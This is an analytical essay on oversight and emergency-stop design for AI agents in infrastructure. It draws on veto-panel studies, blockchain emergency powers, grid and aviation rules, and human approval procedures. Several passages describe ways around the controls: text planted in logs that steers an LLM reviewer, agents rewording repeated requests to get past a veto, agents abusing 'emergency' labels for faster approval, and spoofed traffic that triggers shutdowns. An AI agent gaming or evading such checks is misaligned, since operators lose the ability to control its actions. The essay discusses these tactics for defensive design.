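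Vetoes reduced unsafe approvals from about 22 to about 2 in 600 unsafe trials, and increased false vetoes from about 33 to about 39 in 1,250 safe ones. About a third of the trials were therefore unsafe, and the trade-off is worse when unsafe proposals are rarer. Suppose that an operator's agents make 100,000 proposals, of which 1 in 1,000 is unsafe. At the same rates, vetoes would stop about 3 more unsafe changes and block about 500 more safe ones, or roughly 150 false vetoes for each unsafe change stopped. That is still worthwhile for deleting databases, where a false veto usually does little harm, but not for routine changes that anyone can undo. Giving veto rights only to critical roles, as He and Yu do, limits the number of false vetoes.

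The results exclude the test set's 30 ambiguous scenarios, in which the evidence omits something important, such as whether every program that uses a password has received the new one. He and Yu consider rejection or escalation the right response to these scenarios. Excluding them makes the percentages easier to interpret, but reviewers are most likely to make mistakes on such cases, and real requests often have incomplete evidence.

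The median review took 1.45 seconds for low-risk changes, which had two reviewers, and 4.12 seconds for high-risk changes, which had seven. Reviewing a high-risk change cost about 8 cents.

He and Yu also wrote the Distributed Trust Framework, and both systems belong to their OpenKedge project. The two papers therefore present one team's evidence on its own designs, and no other team has yet repeated the result.

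### Mistakes that reviewers share

If $n$ veto holders each wrongly reject a share $f$ of safe actions, and their mistakes are independent, the share of safe actions that passes is

$$(1-f)^n$$

If five veto holders each wrongly reject 5 per cent of safe actions, and their errors are independent, only $0.95^5$, or 77 per cent, of safe actions get through, even though each veto holder seems accurate alone.

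In return, an unsafe action passes only if every veto holder misses it. Three independent reviewers who each miss 18.5 per cent, the figure for self-review in He and Yu's test, jointly miss

$$0.185^3 \approx 0.6\%$$

If all three always make the same mistakes, they still miss 18.5 per cent, and the second and third reviewers add nothing.

Real reviewers fall between these extremes. A simple model is that on a share $c$ of actions all the reviewers give the same answer, and on the rest they judge independently. The correlation between any two reviewers' mistakes is then $c$, and for reviewers who each miss a share $m$ of unsafe actions, the joint miss rate is

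$$c\,m + (1-c)\,m^n$$

| Correlation | Three reviewers miss | Five veto holders pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% of unsafe actions | 77% of safe actions |
| 0.39 | 7.6% | 84% |
| 1 | 18.5% | 95% |

Correlation makes vetoes cheaper because the false vetoes overlap, but it also makes them much less useful.

The middle row uses a correlation that Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured among nine language models from seven families. Each model judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people per pair. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation $\bar\phi$, the number of independent votes they are worth is

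$$n_{eff} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

More judges of the same kind could never raise this above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the nine were unanimous, they were right only 90.9 per cent of the time. The panel scored 72.0 per cent, and its best member scored 71.8. More elaborate ways of combining the votes barely helped.

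Judging sentences is very different from reviewing a change to a database, and people often disagreed about the sentences too. Most of the models are also well behind current ones. But Kohli found much the same dependence in a task of choosing the better of two answers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a separate audit of language models as judges, also found that majority votes did not reliably improve verdicts, because the votes were not independent.

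He and Yu simulated the effect on their own panel by resampling its votes with different correlations. Unsafe approvals rose from 0.1 per cent with no correlation to 0.8 per cent at a correlation of 0.5 and 8.4 per cent at 1. These figures are much better than those of the simple model, partly because high-risk panels have seven reviewers and partly because every shared mistake in the simple model affects all the reviewers at once. He and Yu acknowledge that correlations between pairs can miss mistakes that three or more reviewers share.

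Their diversity limit could also do little because the prototype used only four models. At least two of the seven reviewers on every panel therefore used the same model.

Using different models doesn't help if they all read the same wrong data. He and Yu warn that evaluators that share a data source or blind spot give less protection than the same number of independent ones. If seven language models are judging whether to delete backups, a short program that counts the restore points in the backup system's catalogue would be a better veto holder than an eighth language model, because it is unlikely to make the same mistakes.

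### Deadlock

When a group has several veto holders, there may be no available action that all of them accept, as happened under unanimity in the Santander study. The compromise procedure prevented endless discussion by limiting the number of rounds, but it rejected any proposal that hadn't passed by the last round, so the disagreement could remain unsettled.

A deadlock does little harm if the proposal was to delete an old database. But if a reactor is overheating and one reviewer vetoes the cooling pump while another vetoes a shutdown, the reactor keeps heating. The operator should therefore specify beforehand what happens if the reviewers don't agree in time. A plant's independent shutdown system should never have to wait for the vote.

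Votes can also fail to take effect because the system keeps changing. In Semantic Quorum Assurance, each vote refers to a counter that increases whenever a change goes through, so that nobody can use an approval based on an old state. If one counter covered the whole platform and other changes went through every 4 seconds on average, a high-risk review lasting 4.12 seconds would finish before the next change only about 36 per cent of the time, and would otherwise have to start again. To avoid this, He and Yu give each database or group of programs its own counter.

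### Captured veto holders

The power to block an action is also useful to an attacker. A language-model reviewer has to read logs and other text that outsiders may be able to influence, and it may mistakenly follow instructions in that text. He and Yu discuss attacks of this kind that try to get a harmful change approved. Their panel limits the damage because one compromised reviewer can't reach the approval threshold alone.

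An attacker who manipulates one agent with veto power can block a decision without influencing any other agent. For example, an attacker who has broken into a database could plant a line in its error log that leads the security reviewer to reject every repair. The veto threshold may not prevent this, because the reviewer's confidence depends partly on its past record, which may be excellent. Operators should therefore track how often each veto holder rejects requests and investigate any sudden increase, which would be visible in the votes that the Distributed Trust Framework stores.

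Veto holders can also abuse their power without any outside attack. In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) accept that governments or other interests might capture a committee that could veto military uses of AI research, and use it to suppress legitimate work. Their remedies include a narrow scope, triggers defined in advance, written reasons, an independent appeal and a yearly review of every veto. In one example, a veto needs five of eight votes, so no single member can impose it.

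Sahoo and colleagues did not test their proposals. The same remedies can apply to infrastructure, but on a much shorter timescale than the weeks these committees have to deliberate.

### Reasons, expiry and appeal

A veto should come with a reason that someone else can check. In the Santander study's compromise procedure, an objection counts only if it identifies a concrete defect, such as a missing case in a proof. It then stands until the reviewer withdraws it or accepts a rebuttal. For a database, "this volume holds the only restore point" meets that standard because anyone can look in the backup catalogue, while "this seems risky" gives no specific claim to check. Missing information should also count as a reason if the reviewer names what is missing, because otherwise reviewers could not object in the cases where caution matters most.

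The reason for a veto also indicates when it should expire. For example, an objection that a volume holds the only restore point no longer applies once staff have made and tested another copy. The request should then go to a new vote rather than straight to execution, because other conditions may have changed.

An appeal needs a judge who is independent of both the veto holder and the agent that made the proposal. The judge should see the stated reason and the evidence, and should be able to overturn a veto that rests on a factual error or falls outside the veto holder's field. In the shop, for example, the recovery reviewer shouldn't be able to veto a deletion because of the schedule.

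An agent must not be able to get past a veto by repeating its request. If a review wrongly approves 18.5 per cent of unsafe actions, independently each time, an agent that submits the same unsafe deletion five times has a 64 per cent chance of getting it approved. A model's answers to identical requests are usually more consistent than this, but an agent that rewords its justification each time may have an even higher chance. The gate should therefore identify repeated requests by their target and action, whatever the wording, and keep the veto in force until the agent supplies new evidence or an appeal succeeds.

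## Who may order an emergency stop, and whose order prevails

A panel of reviewers can take its time over a deletion, but when equipment is already failing, someone has to be able to act without waiting for a quorum. The operator has to decide beforehand who can trigger a stop (its authority) and how much the stop affects (its scope).

In the town's water system, the narrowest stop revokes one agent's credentials and leaves the pumps running under their local controllers. A wider one closes the tank's inlet valve, and the widest cuts power to the whole pumping station, including pumps that were working properly. A narrow stop disturbs fewer people, but whoever orders it has to know where the fault is. One operator, a committee or a program could have the power to order either kind, or the decision could be put to a vote.

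### Emergency powers on blockchains

The largest set of measurements comes from blockchains, which are transaction records that many independent computers keep jointly, usually without a single owner. Programs on a blockchain can hold other people's money and pay it out automatically, so a thief who finds a mistake in a program may be able to take all the money it holds. Many blockchains therefore have emergency powers, even though users often chose these blockchains because nobody was supposed to be in charge.

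*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) sorts these powers by five scopes and three kinds of authority. The first kind is a fixed group of key holders, one or a few of whom can act with their cryptographic keys. The second is a council with a limited emergency mandate. The third is the whole community, which typically decides by a vote weighted by how much money each member holds in the system. The table gives one of the paper's examples for each combination of scope and authority.

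| Scope | Key holders | Council | Community vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | BNB Chain halt, 2022 | Poly Network response, 2021 | Ethereum's rewriting of its record, 2016 |
| One currency | Tether's freezes | Gnosis bridge freeze, 2025 | Yearn's recovery of stolen tokens |
| One application | Beanstalk shutdown, 2022 | Aave's guardians | MakerDAO's emergency shutdown, since withdrawn |
| One function | Compound's price-feed pauses, 2021 | Aave's pauses of single markets | MakerDAO's currency-exchange pause, 2023 |
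| One account | Sonic's freeze, 2025 | Flow's account restrictions, 2025 | Sui's vote on stolen funds, 2025 |

An emergency stop can be narrowed after it begins. When someone created counterfeit tokens on the Flow network in December 2025, the operators of its computers halted the whole network, then narrowed the restriction to 1,060 accounts, less than 0.01 per cent of the total. A narrow stop can also fail to contain a theft. Sonic froze a suspected thief's accounts within two hours, but 78.5 per cent of the money was still taken because signed permissions let a different account move it.

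### The cost of being able to intervene

Elem and Talmon express the choice as a cost to minimise. For an emergency arrangement $m$ and possible incidents $h$,

$$\text{Cost}(m) = C(m) + \sum_h \Pr[h]\,\big(T(m)\,D(h) + B(m)\big)$$

$C(m)$ is the trust the system loses because the power exists, even if nobody ever uses it. $T(m)$ is the time needed to contain an incident, $D(h)$ the damage per unit of time, and $B(m)$ the disruption that the stop itself causes.

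Consider an imaginary exchange that holds $50 million, faces a 10 per cent chance of an attack in the coming year, and loses $1 million in business from any stop. Distrust costs it $2 million if key holders have the emergency power, $1 million if a council does, and nothing if a stop needs a vote. Key holders take 30 minutes to act, the council 75 minutes, and a vote three days. The expected costs, in millions of dollars, are:

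| Who can stop the exchange | Thief takes $10 million an hour | Thief takes everything in one minute |
|---|---|---|
| Key holders | 2.6 | 7.1 |
| Council | 2.35 | 6.1 |
| Vote | 5.1 | 5.1 |

The council is the cheapest of the three against a slow theft. All three act too late against an instant theft, which finishes within a single transaction, so the exchange should not pay for a faster stop to prevent one. The useful protection there is a gate that checks transactions before they take effect, which Elem and Talmon discuss as a separate kind of mechanism. The table caps the loss at $50 million. Their formula has no such cap and would put the cost of a vote in the slow case at $72.1 million, mostly for money that the exchange never had.

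### What 705 incidents show

Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026. An emergency mechanism could have helped in 601 of them, which had total losses of $9.6 billion. They excluded frauds, and collapses such as that of the exchange FTX, because no pause could have prevented them. Somebody used an emergency mechanism in 130 of the 601 cases. Those 130 account for $7.5 billion, or 78 per cent, of the losses, so the powers were mostly used where the most money was at stake.

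Their figures on speed and success come from a much smaller set of 52 cases with verified details:

| Authority | Cases | Time to contain | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key holders | 37 | About 30 minutes | 39.1% |
| Council | 8 | 60 to 90 minutes | 48.6% |
| Community vote | 6 | Days to weeks | 73.2% |

The ranking by speed is plausible, since larger groups take longer to agree. The success rates are much weaker evidence. For votes, success mostly means recovering money after the theft, while for key holders it means stopping the theft. Eight councils are too few to establish that councils do better than key holders. Elsewhere in the paper, Elem and Talmon contradict these percentages by writing that key holders are more reliable than councils. The rows also add up to 51 cases instead of 52.

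The losses are heavy-tailed, with fewer than 50 of the 601 cases causing about 80 per cent of the total. Elem and Talmon also fit a power law with an exponent of 1.33, in which the frequency of losses falls off only gradually with their size. They cite a statistical test with $p < 0.001$ as confirmation, but in the usual version of that test, a small $p$ means that the data do *not* fit the curve. Even without the power law, the concentration of losses makes an average of past losses a poor guide to $D(h)$, because one future attack could cause larger losses than all the earlier ones together.

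The standing cost $C(m)$ is the least certain quantity. Elem and Talmon lower it when a community likes its emergency powers and raise it when the community does not. They used a program to score the tone of 271 online posts and found an average of +0.028 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is almost neutral. They did not compare these scores with what users paid or withdrew, so the posts show how people felt but not how large the cost is.

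### What carries over to a plant

The points about scope and authority, and the advice to build narrow stops before an emergency, apply equally well to a refinery or a cloud platform, but the response times do not. If the first alarm on the town's tank sounds at 3.8 metres and the pump is stuck at full flow, the water reaches the brim in 20 minutes. Key holders who take 30 minutes to act would be too late to keep the street from flooding. A plant needs automatic protection against hazards that develop this quickly, and can leave slower ones to people.

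The formula treats the disruption from a stop as equally harmful whatever its length, because Elem and Talmon reason that a three-hour pause is not three times as harmful as a one-hour pause. For the tank, the harm depends almost entirely on length, because the town would not notice a 30-minute stop but would run out of water during a two-hour one. A stop in a plant therefore needs a time limit or a plan for what follows it.

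Blockchain users can also undo some losses by agreement, but physical losses, such as petrol escaping from a tank, cannot be reversed this way. After a theft on the Sui network in May 2025, the operators of its computers froze $162 million. A vote then authorised the recovery of that money, with 90.9 per cent of the stake in favour.

Balancer, a trading application, set its power to pause its pools of money in an emergency to expire after a fixed time, so that users would eventually be free of it. When an attacker struck in November 2025, the team paused the newer pools in time, but its power to pause the older ones had expired and the theft there succeeded. A plant's flood protection should never lapse like this, although a person's emergency permissions should expire because they otherwise tend to outlast the emergency.

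### A power to stop and a power to act

An emergency stop has only one effect, which engineers can study beforehand. If stopping leaves the plant safe, a mistaken stop only loses some production, so the plant can let any worker press the button. An emergency power to *act* is much broader. Someone who can run any command in a crisis can restart a pump, restore an old database or delete a live one, and no prior analysis covers all of these. Such a power should require narrower permission and more evidence, even though the person asking for it is in a hurry.

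Break-glass access gives its holder the power to act in an emergency. In the Distributed Trust Framework, He and Yu treat it as a set of emergency rules and explicitly not as a bypass. The number and kinds of approval may change, but the framework still requires the usual justification, limited credential and evidence record, and a review must follow. Emergency actions get less checking beforehand, but their shorter-lived credentials also leave less time to do harm. In the prototype, the median emergency credential lasts 120 seconds, compared with 300 seconds for ordinary destructive actions.

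He and Yu report that the framework successfully processed all break-glass requests in their test. They do not report how many approvals an emergency request needed, or whether the framework could recognise a request falsely presented as urgent. An agent may use the word "emergency" often if it learns that the word gets faster approval, so reviewers should afterwards count each agent's emergency requests.

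A two-minute credential lasts long enough to restart one server, but a ten-step repair would need a series of credentials, each with its own approval. The design also depends on its evaluators, credential service and evidence store, which in the prototype all run on the same cloud provider as the equipment they govern. An outage at the provider could disable emergency access just when staff need it. A sealed offline credential that raises an alarm when used would give staff access in that case.

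Camponês, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Privocracy*, propose a vote instead. Their system intercepts sensitive commands on Linux servers and asks a group of people to approve or reject each one, without revealing how anybody voted. In an emergency, it can stop counting early. If a command needs a share $t$ of the votes, the system makes its first count when it has received a share

$$t_e = 1 - \frac{1-t}{2}$$

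A threshold of 0.6 gives $t_e = 0.8$, so with ten equal voters, six must approve, and the first count takes place after eight votes. If six or more have approved by then, the command passes, because the last two votes cannot change that. If three or fewer have approved, it fails, because two more approvals would bring the total only to five. If four or five have approved, the system has to wait for more votes.

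Counting the votes early always gives the same result as counting all ten. An emergency makes the decision faster but doesn't change the standard for approval. Camponês and colleagues contrast this with an earlier system, COLBAC, which gives selected people temporary unrestricted access in an emergency.

The time the method saves depends on the slowest voters it still needs. In tests with voters who answered instantly, a decision took between 0.2 and 2.9 seconds with four voters, depending on the network, and about 100 seconds with 60. To see how real voters behave, Camponês and colleagues looked at nearly 2,800 elections of Wikipedia administrators. Half the votes arrived in the first fifth of the voting period and three quarters by about the middle, after which voting slowed. The researchers take this as support for emergency votes, but a threshold of 0.6 requires four fifths of the votes,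 a share reached only in the slower second half. People would presumably answer an alarm faster than they vote in a Wikipedia election, except in the middle of the night.

### Orders that a power station must obey

On a power grid, both stopping and refusing to stop can cause an accident. Hundreds of companies own parts of the same grid, so rules have to settle whose order prevails. In North America, these rules come from the mandatory reliability standards that NERC sets for the high-voltage grid.

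A reliability coordinator oversees a wide area. Under it, transmission operators run the lines and balancing authorities keep generation equal to demand. Any of them can issue an Operating Instruction, which NERC defines as a command by real-time operating personnel to change or preserve the state of grid equipment. Discussing options does not count. For most spoken instructions, the recipient repeats the words back and the sender confirms them, so both know that an order was given and what it was.

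Under the standards IRO-001 and TOP-001, the recipient of an order must comply unless it physically cannot, or unless complying would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. If it cannot comply, it must tell the sender. For example, if the coordinator orders a power station to raise its output by 50 megawatts, the station can refuse if a boiler tube is leaking, but not because electricity is cheap that day or because its staff think another station should do it.

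These grounds would be a good model for an AI agent that runs a generator. They are short, others can check them, and they do not allow the agent to refuse merely because it disagrees with the plan. A gate could store the equipment limits and, on the agent's behalf, refuse instructions that exceed them. The definition's reference to operating personnel also suggests that an agent's recommendation does not bind anyone until a human operator issues it as an instruction.

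### Load shedding

The most drastic instruction is load shedding, which means disconnecting some customers to protect the grid as a whole. During the Texas cold snap of February 2021, so many generators failed that the grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, protective equipment would have started to disconnect other generators too. Operators at ERCOT, which manages the Texas grid, kept it running by ordering utilities to cut off customers in stages, eventually reducing demand by 20,000 megawatts.

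Often there is no time to give an order. Frequency falls when generators supply less power than customers use, because the difference comes out of the energy of their spinning rotors. To a first approximation,

$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{f_0}{2H}\,\Delta P$$

where $f_0$ is the normal frequency, $\Delta P$ the shortfall as a share of the generators' capacity, and $H$ the number of seconds for which the rotors' energy could supply full output. With a normal frequency of 50 hertz, an $H$ of 4 seconds and a shortfall of 10 per cent, the frequency falls by 0.625 hertz per second and reaches 49 hertz in 1.6 seconds. In continental Europe, relays start disconnecting blocks of customers automatically at that level. No control room approves the action, and none could reverse it in time.

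### The Iberian blackout of 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power within about 90 seconds. During the collapse, many protective devices worked as they had been set to. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, published by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, summarises the official investigation by a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators. The panel's leaders came from Austria and Hungary, which the blackout had not affected.

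The problem was high voltage. Alternating current carries reactive power, which flows back and forth to maintain electric and magnetic fields but delivers no net energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the local voltage. Many of Spain's wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When such a plant reduced its output or disconnected, it absorbed less reactive power, and the voltage around it rose.

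Generators and transformers have overvoltage protection, which disconnects them before high voltage damages them. Each disconnection on that day removed more absorption, raised the voltage further and set off the next one. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the findings, gives the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts disconnect in Granada |
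| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and the peninsula loses step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are open |

A small rise in voltage can set off a cascade of disconnections. In a simplified example with invented numbers, three solar plants are set to disconnect at 436, 438 and 440 kilovolts, and each disconnection raises the voltage by 3 kilovolts. If the voltage drifts up to 436, the first plant disconnects and raises it to 439. The second then disconnects and raises it to 442, which disconnects the third. If all three had been set at 445, none would have disconnected. Each setting protects its own plant, but someone looking at only one plant could not see the cascade.

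The actual voltage margin was just as thin. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the final report, Spanish rules let the 400-kilovolt grid run at up to 435 kilovolts, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. Some generators were set to disconnect below the required voltage, and some tripped instantly instead of waiting for a brief peak to pass. Janusz Bialek notes in slides for EPRG (2026), a Cambridge energy research group, that the transmission voltage was still under its 435-kilovolt limit when the second group of plants disconnected. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, called for a review of protection settings to avoid "incorrect disconnections", though it had an interest in directing attention to the generators.

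### When load shedding made things worse

As generators went offline, the frequency fell and automatic load shedding began. According to Power Magazine, the panel found that load shedding worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. It was designed for a shortage of generation. Disconnecting customers raises the voltage because it removes equipment that absorbs reactive power and leaves the lines more lightly loaded. Bialek, in a slide presentation, and Agora Energiewende, a German energy think tank, both conclude that load shedding pushed the voltage up further. ENTSO-E's diagram of the causes also shows the lost absorption by customers' equipment contributing to the collapse.

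Load shedding can worsen a power shortage where customers have rooftop solar. If a district uses 10 megawatts and its roofs produce 12, disconnecting it takes 2 megawatts away from the grid. The panel recommends that relays first check the direction of the power flow and leave a district connected if it is supplying the grid.

Operators could also use shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. About 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Staff had disconnected some of the rest minutes earlier, when the voltage was low, and there was no time to reconnect it by hand. The panel wants this switching automated. It also found that more spinning machinery would not have kept the peninsula synchronised with the European grid, although a lack of it was a popular explanation at the time.

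The protective trips should stay outside the control room's power, because a relay must trip within milliseconds to protect a transformer, too fast for anyone to approve it first. Grid codes instead give priority to the grid's need for the generator up to a certain voltage and for a certain number of seconds. Beyond that, the generator's own safety takes priority. The panel recommends verifying the actual settings and keeping the normal operating range well below them, because the arrangement works only if both are done.

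Cloud platforms can fail in the same way. Suppose ten servers each run at 90 per cent of capacity, and an agent on each one withdraws it from service above 95 per cent. If one server fails, the other nine have to run at 100 per cent, so their agents, each following a sensible rule, withdraw them all and the site goes down. The load balancer Envoy guards against this with a "panic threshold". If fewer than half the servers (by default) report that they are healthy, Envoy ignores the reports and sends traffic to all of them. An operator with many agents needs a similar limit on how many can stop at once.

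### Überlingen and the rule that followed

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo jet collided near Überlingen, in southern Germany, after two safety authorities gave opposite orders. An air traffic controller in Zurich, working alone at two screens, noticed late that the planes were approaching each other at 36,000 feet and told the Tupolev to descend.

Both aircraft also carried TCAS, an automatic system that detects other aircraft by radio and instructs the crew how to avoid them. The two units coordinate, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". Seven seconds after the controller's first order, TCAS issued a climb command to the Tupolev's crew and a descend command to the Boeing's. The Boeing's crew obeyed. The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend on the controller's order, and they kept descending when he repeated it. The aircraft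 collided about 36 seconds after the TCAS commands, and all 71 people on board died.

Neither order was wrong by itself. The controller had given the Boeing no instruction, so without TCAS it would have stayed level:

| | Boeing follows TCAS and descends | Boeing stays level |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs** | They separate | They separate |
| **Tupolev follows the controller and descends** | They collide | They separate |

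In the 2002 Überlingen collision, the danger came from the Tupolev crew following the controller while the Boeing crew followed TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system. Germany's accident investigators found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and that the Tupolev crew's manuals did not clearly give it priority. The controller did not know what TCAS had ordered. The Boeing crew reported their descent by radio 23 seconds after it began, but he did not take it in. Two Japanese airliners had already narrowly missed each other in January 2001, after one crew followed a controller against TCAS.

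Under procedures that the International Civil Aviation Organization changed in 2003, a pilot must follow a TCAS command even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, and must not manoeuvre against it. Once a pilot reports such a command, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or nearby ground still take precedence over TCAS.

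The rule gives priority, for less than a minute, to the one authority that coordinates both aircraft, and requires the other to stand back. It does not rank machines above people in general. Infrastructure agents need the same arrangement. If a town's water tank is too full, an operator might close the inlet while an agent opens a drain. Either action alone would lower the water, but together they could leave the town without any. Whichever has priority, the other must receive a signal when it loses control of the tank and another when it may resume.

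For most plants, a sensible ranking would give the independent protection system the highest priority, followed by a stop ordered by any person, then an operator's override, and finally the agent's commands. A start command should never cancel a stop, whoever sends it. Equipment that must keep running, such as a reactor's cooling pump, needs its own ranking, in which a stop must also meet conditions.

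### An agent that decides whether to reboot a plant

In the arrangements described so far, people or fixed devices trigger the stop. Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, gave that role to a learning agent. The agent defends a small industrial network against intruders, and one of the actions it can take is to restart the process that the network controls.

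The network is built in software and has two operator screens, an engineering workstation and two controllers that each run a water tank. An intruder tries to find the machines, break into one, learn how it controls the tanks and then tamper with them. The agent cannot see any of this directly, but every 30 seconds it receives six counts of data packets travelling between parts of the network. It can then do nothing, or reset one of the three supervisory machines, one of the two tank processes, or everything. A reset reboots the target and changes its address and passwords, which locks the intruder out but may interrupt operation.

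Le and Stadler trained the agent by reinforcement learning to keep its total penalty low. In each 30-second period, a tank under attack adds 10 points, and a machine the intruder controls adds 1.5, or 3.5 once the intruder has learned how to control the tanks from it. Resetting a machine adds 2 points, resetting a tank process adds 3, and resetting everything adds 12.

These penalties determine how sure the agent must be that someone has corrupted a tank before it resets the tank. If the agent assigns this probability $p$, a reset saves an expected $10p$ points in the next period alone and incurs a 3-point penalty. The reset is worthwhile when $p > 0.3$, so the agent could be right to restart a tank that is probably healthy. If the corruption would otherwise last longer than one period, a lower probability is enough. The reset penalty is the same whether the tank is half full or nearly empty.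 But in a chemical plant, an interruption might be harmless at noon and dangerous an hour later, in the middle of a reaction.

The best version of the agent keeps 500 guesses about the state of the network and updates them with every set of packet counts. In 20 trials against each of three kinds of intruder, it came close to a version that could see everything and did better than two versions that worked directly from recent counts. Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, points out that the guesses rely on a model of how the intruder behaves, which a defender of a real plant would not have.

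Every trial also included an intruder, whereas a real plant may go years without one. A year has about 1.05 million 30-second periods, so an agent that wrongly reset something in one of every 10,000 quiet periods would make about 105 needless resets a year, far more than any plant would accept from its shutdown system. Le and Stadler do not report a false-reset rate for quiet periods. They say that their work does not yet consider operational safety and that they plan to include it in tests on an industrial system.

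An operator who wanted to use such an agent could start by limiting its scope. The agent might reset an operator screen on its own, because the local controllers would keep running. For a tank process, a gate could also check the water level before allowing a reset. If a reset can take up to ten minutes, the gate would refuse it when the level is below 1 metre, because with the pump off the town would have less than 17 minutes of water left. It would also refuse if the tank were too full to take ten minutes of water from a pump stuck at full flow. Resetting everything would need a person, and the independent protection should be on a network that the agent cannot reach.

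Because the agent judges by packet counts, an intruder who has learned which traffic patterns trigger a shutdown could imitate them with harmless traffic and make the agent shut down the plant. A daily cap on process resets, after which the agent must call an operator, would limit the damage from both this attack and ordinary false alarms.

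## Whether human operators can use their veto

When an automatic safeguard cannot settle a case, it usually alerts a human operator. The Distributed Trust Framework escalates unclear votes to an operator, and a system that caps automatic resets calls one when it reaches the cap. The operator's veto protects the equipment only if they can use it before the harm occurs.

### How long a veto takes

An operator has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. The equipment then needs time to respond. The veto works if

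$$t_{notice} + t_{understand} + t_{decide} + t_{act} + t_{plant} < t_{available}$$

Suppose the pump on the town's water tank sticks at full flow and an alarm sounds when the water reaches 3.8 metres. The water reaches the flood protection at 4.5 metres 11 minutes 40 seconds after the alarm, and the brim 20 minutes after it. The table gives invented but plausible times in minutes.

| Step | Valve closes by remote control | Someone drives to the valve |
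|---|---|---|
| Notice the alarm | 2 | 2 |
| Check a second gauge | 4 | 4 |
| Decide | 1 | 1 |
| Reach and operate the control | 1 | 15 |
| Valve closes | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **10** | **24** |

An operator using remote control finishes before the protection trips. If someone has to drive to the site, the tank overflows unless the protection works. The alarm would have to sound at about 3.5 metres to leave enough time for the drive.

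Using typical response times also makes a safety calculation too optimistic. Suppose the median remote response takes 10 minutes, and two thirds of responses take between 6 and 16.5 minutes. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about 38 per cent come too late to prevent a trip and 8 per cent too late to prevent a flood. Process engineers usually assume that an operator's response to an alarm fails at least one time in ten, which is the boundary of the weakest safety integrity level.

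A short circuit on a transmission line near a power station leaves far less time. During the fault, the generator cannot send out its power, but the turbine keeps driving the rotor, which runs ahead of the rest of the grid. For a generator at full output, the angle of this lead grows from its starting value $\delta_0$ as

$$\delta(t) = \delta_0 + \frac{\pi f_0}{2H}\,t^2$$

where $f_0$ and $H$ have the same meaning as in the load-shedding formula. With $f_0 = 50$, $H = 4$ and a starting angle of 30°, the lead reaches 80° in 0.21 seconds. If the connection to the grid can carry twice the generator's output before and after the fault, that is about the last moment at which disconnecting the line still lets the generator fall back into step.

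Relays and breakers typically disconnect a faulty high-voltage line within about 0.1 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to approve or veto the action as it happens. In laboratory tests, people need about 0.2 seconds just to press a button when a light comes on. People control the disconnection beforehand, when they choose and test the relay's settings.

Some industries have rules that account for how quickly people can act. German nuclear plants, for example, must be able to control the accidents they are designed for without operator action in the first 30 minutes.

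### Approval and supervision

An operator can hold a veto in two ways. With approval, the agent waits until a person agrees before it acts. With supervision, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt, so the action continues if the operator does not respond.

Suppose that an operator can check 90 per cent of an agent's commands in time, and recognises 80 per cent of the bad ones they check. With approval, bad commands pass only when the operator checks and misjudges them, so the share that passes is $0.9 \times 0.2$, or 18 per cent. With supervision, bad commands also pass when the operator is busy, which raises the share to $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8$, or 28 per cent. However, approval delays 10 per cent of safe commands, while supervision delays none.

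Approval loses this advantage if it becomes routine. If the operator recognises only 60 per cent of bad commands because most requests are harmless, 36 per cent get through, which is worse than under attentive supervision.

*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) sets out a detailed approval procedure. It is one person's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardises internet protocols. The proposal has no official standing and expires on 10 December 2026.

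In Sato's design, a gate outside the agent determines when to ask a person, regardless of how confident the agent is. The gate sends the request to the first person on a list, and if the message cannot be delivered, it contacts the next person immediately. Whoever receives the request can approve the action, approve it with limits, choose another action, end the session or postpone the decision. Each person can postpone only once, by no more than the original time limit. The gate still refuses an approved action if a Cedar rule forbids it.

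While the gate waits for an answer, it blocks every change the agent attempts in that session, although the agent can still read data and make plans. This suits a database, but in a plant, an agent waiting for permission to raise the tank's set point could not stop the pump either. A plant would need to exempt actions that make it safer, or leave them to a separate controller.

Sato also makes stopping harder than approving. The gate rejects an order to end the session unless it includes a written safety reason, while a plain approval needs none. A single word would be enough, because the gate does not check the quality of the reason. But an operator in a hurry should not have to type even that, and the system could ask for the reason after the stop.

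### Experiments on people who supervise automation

Even with enough time, people often miss faults in automation that usually works. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh measured this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). In a flight simulation, 24 volunteers steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines. The volunteers had to catch any engine fault the system missed.

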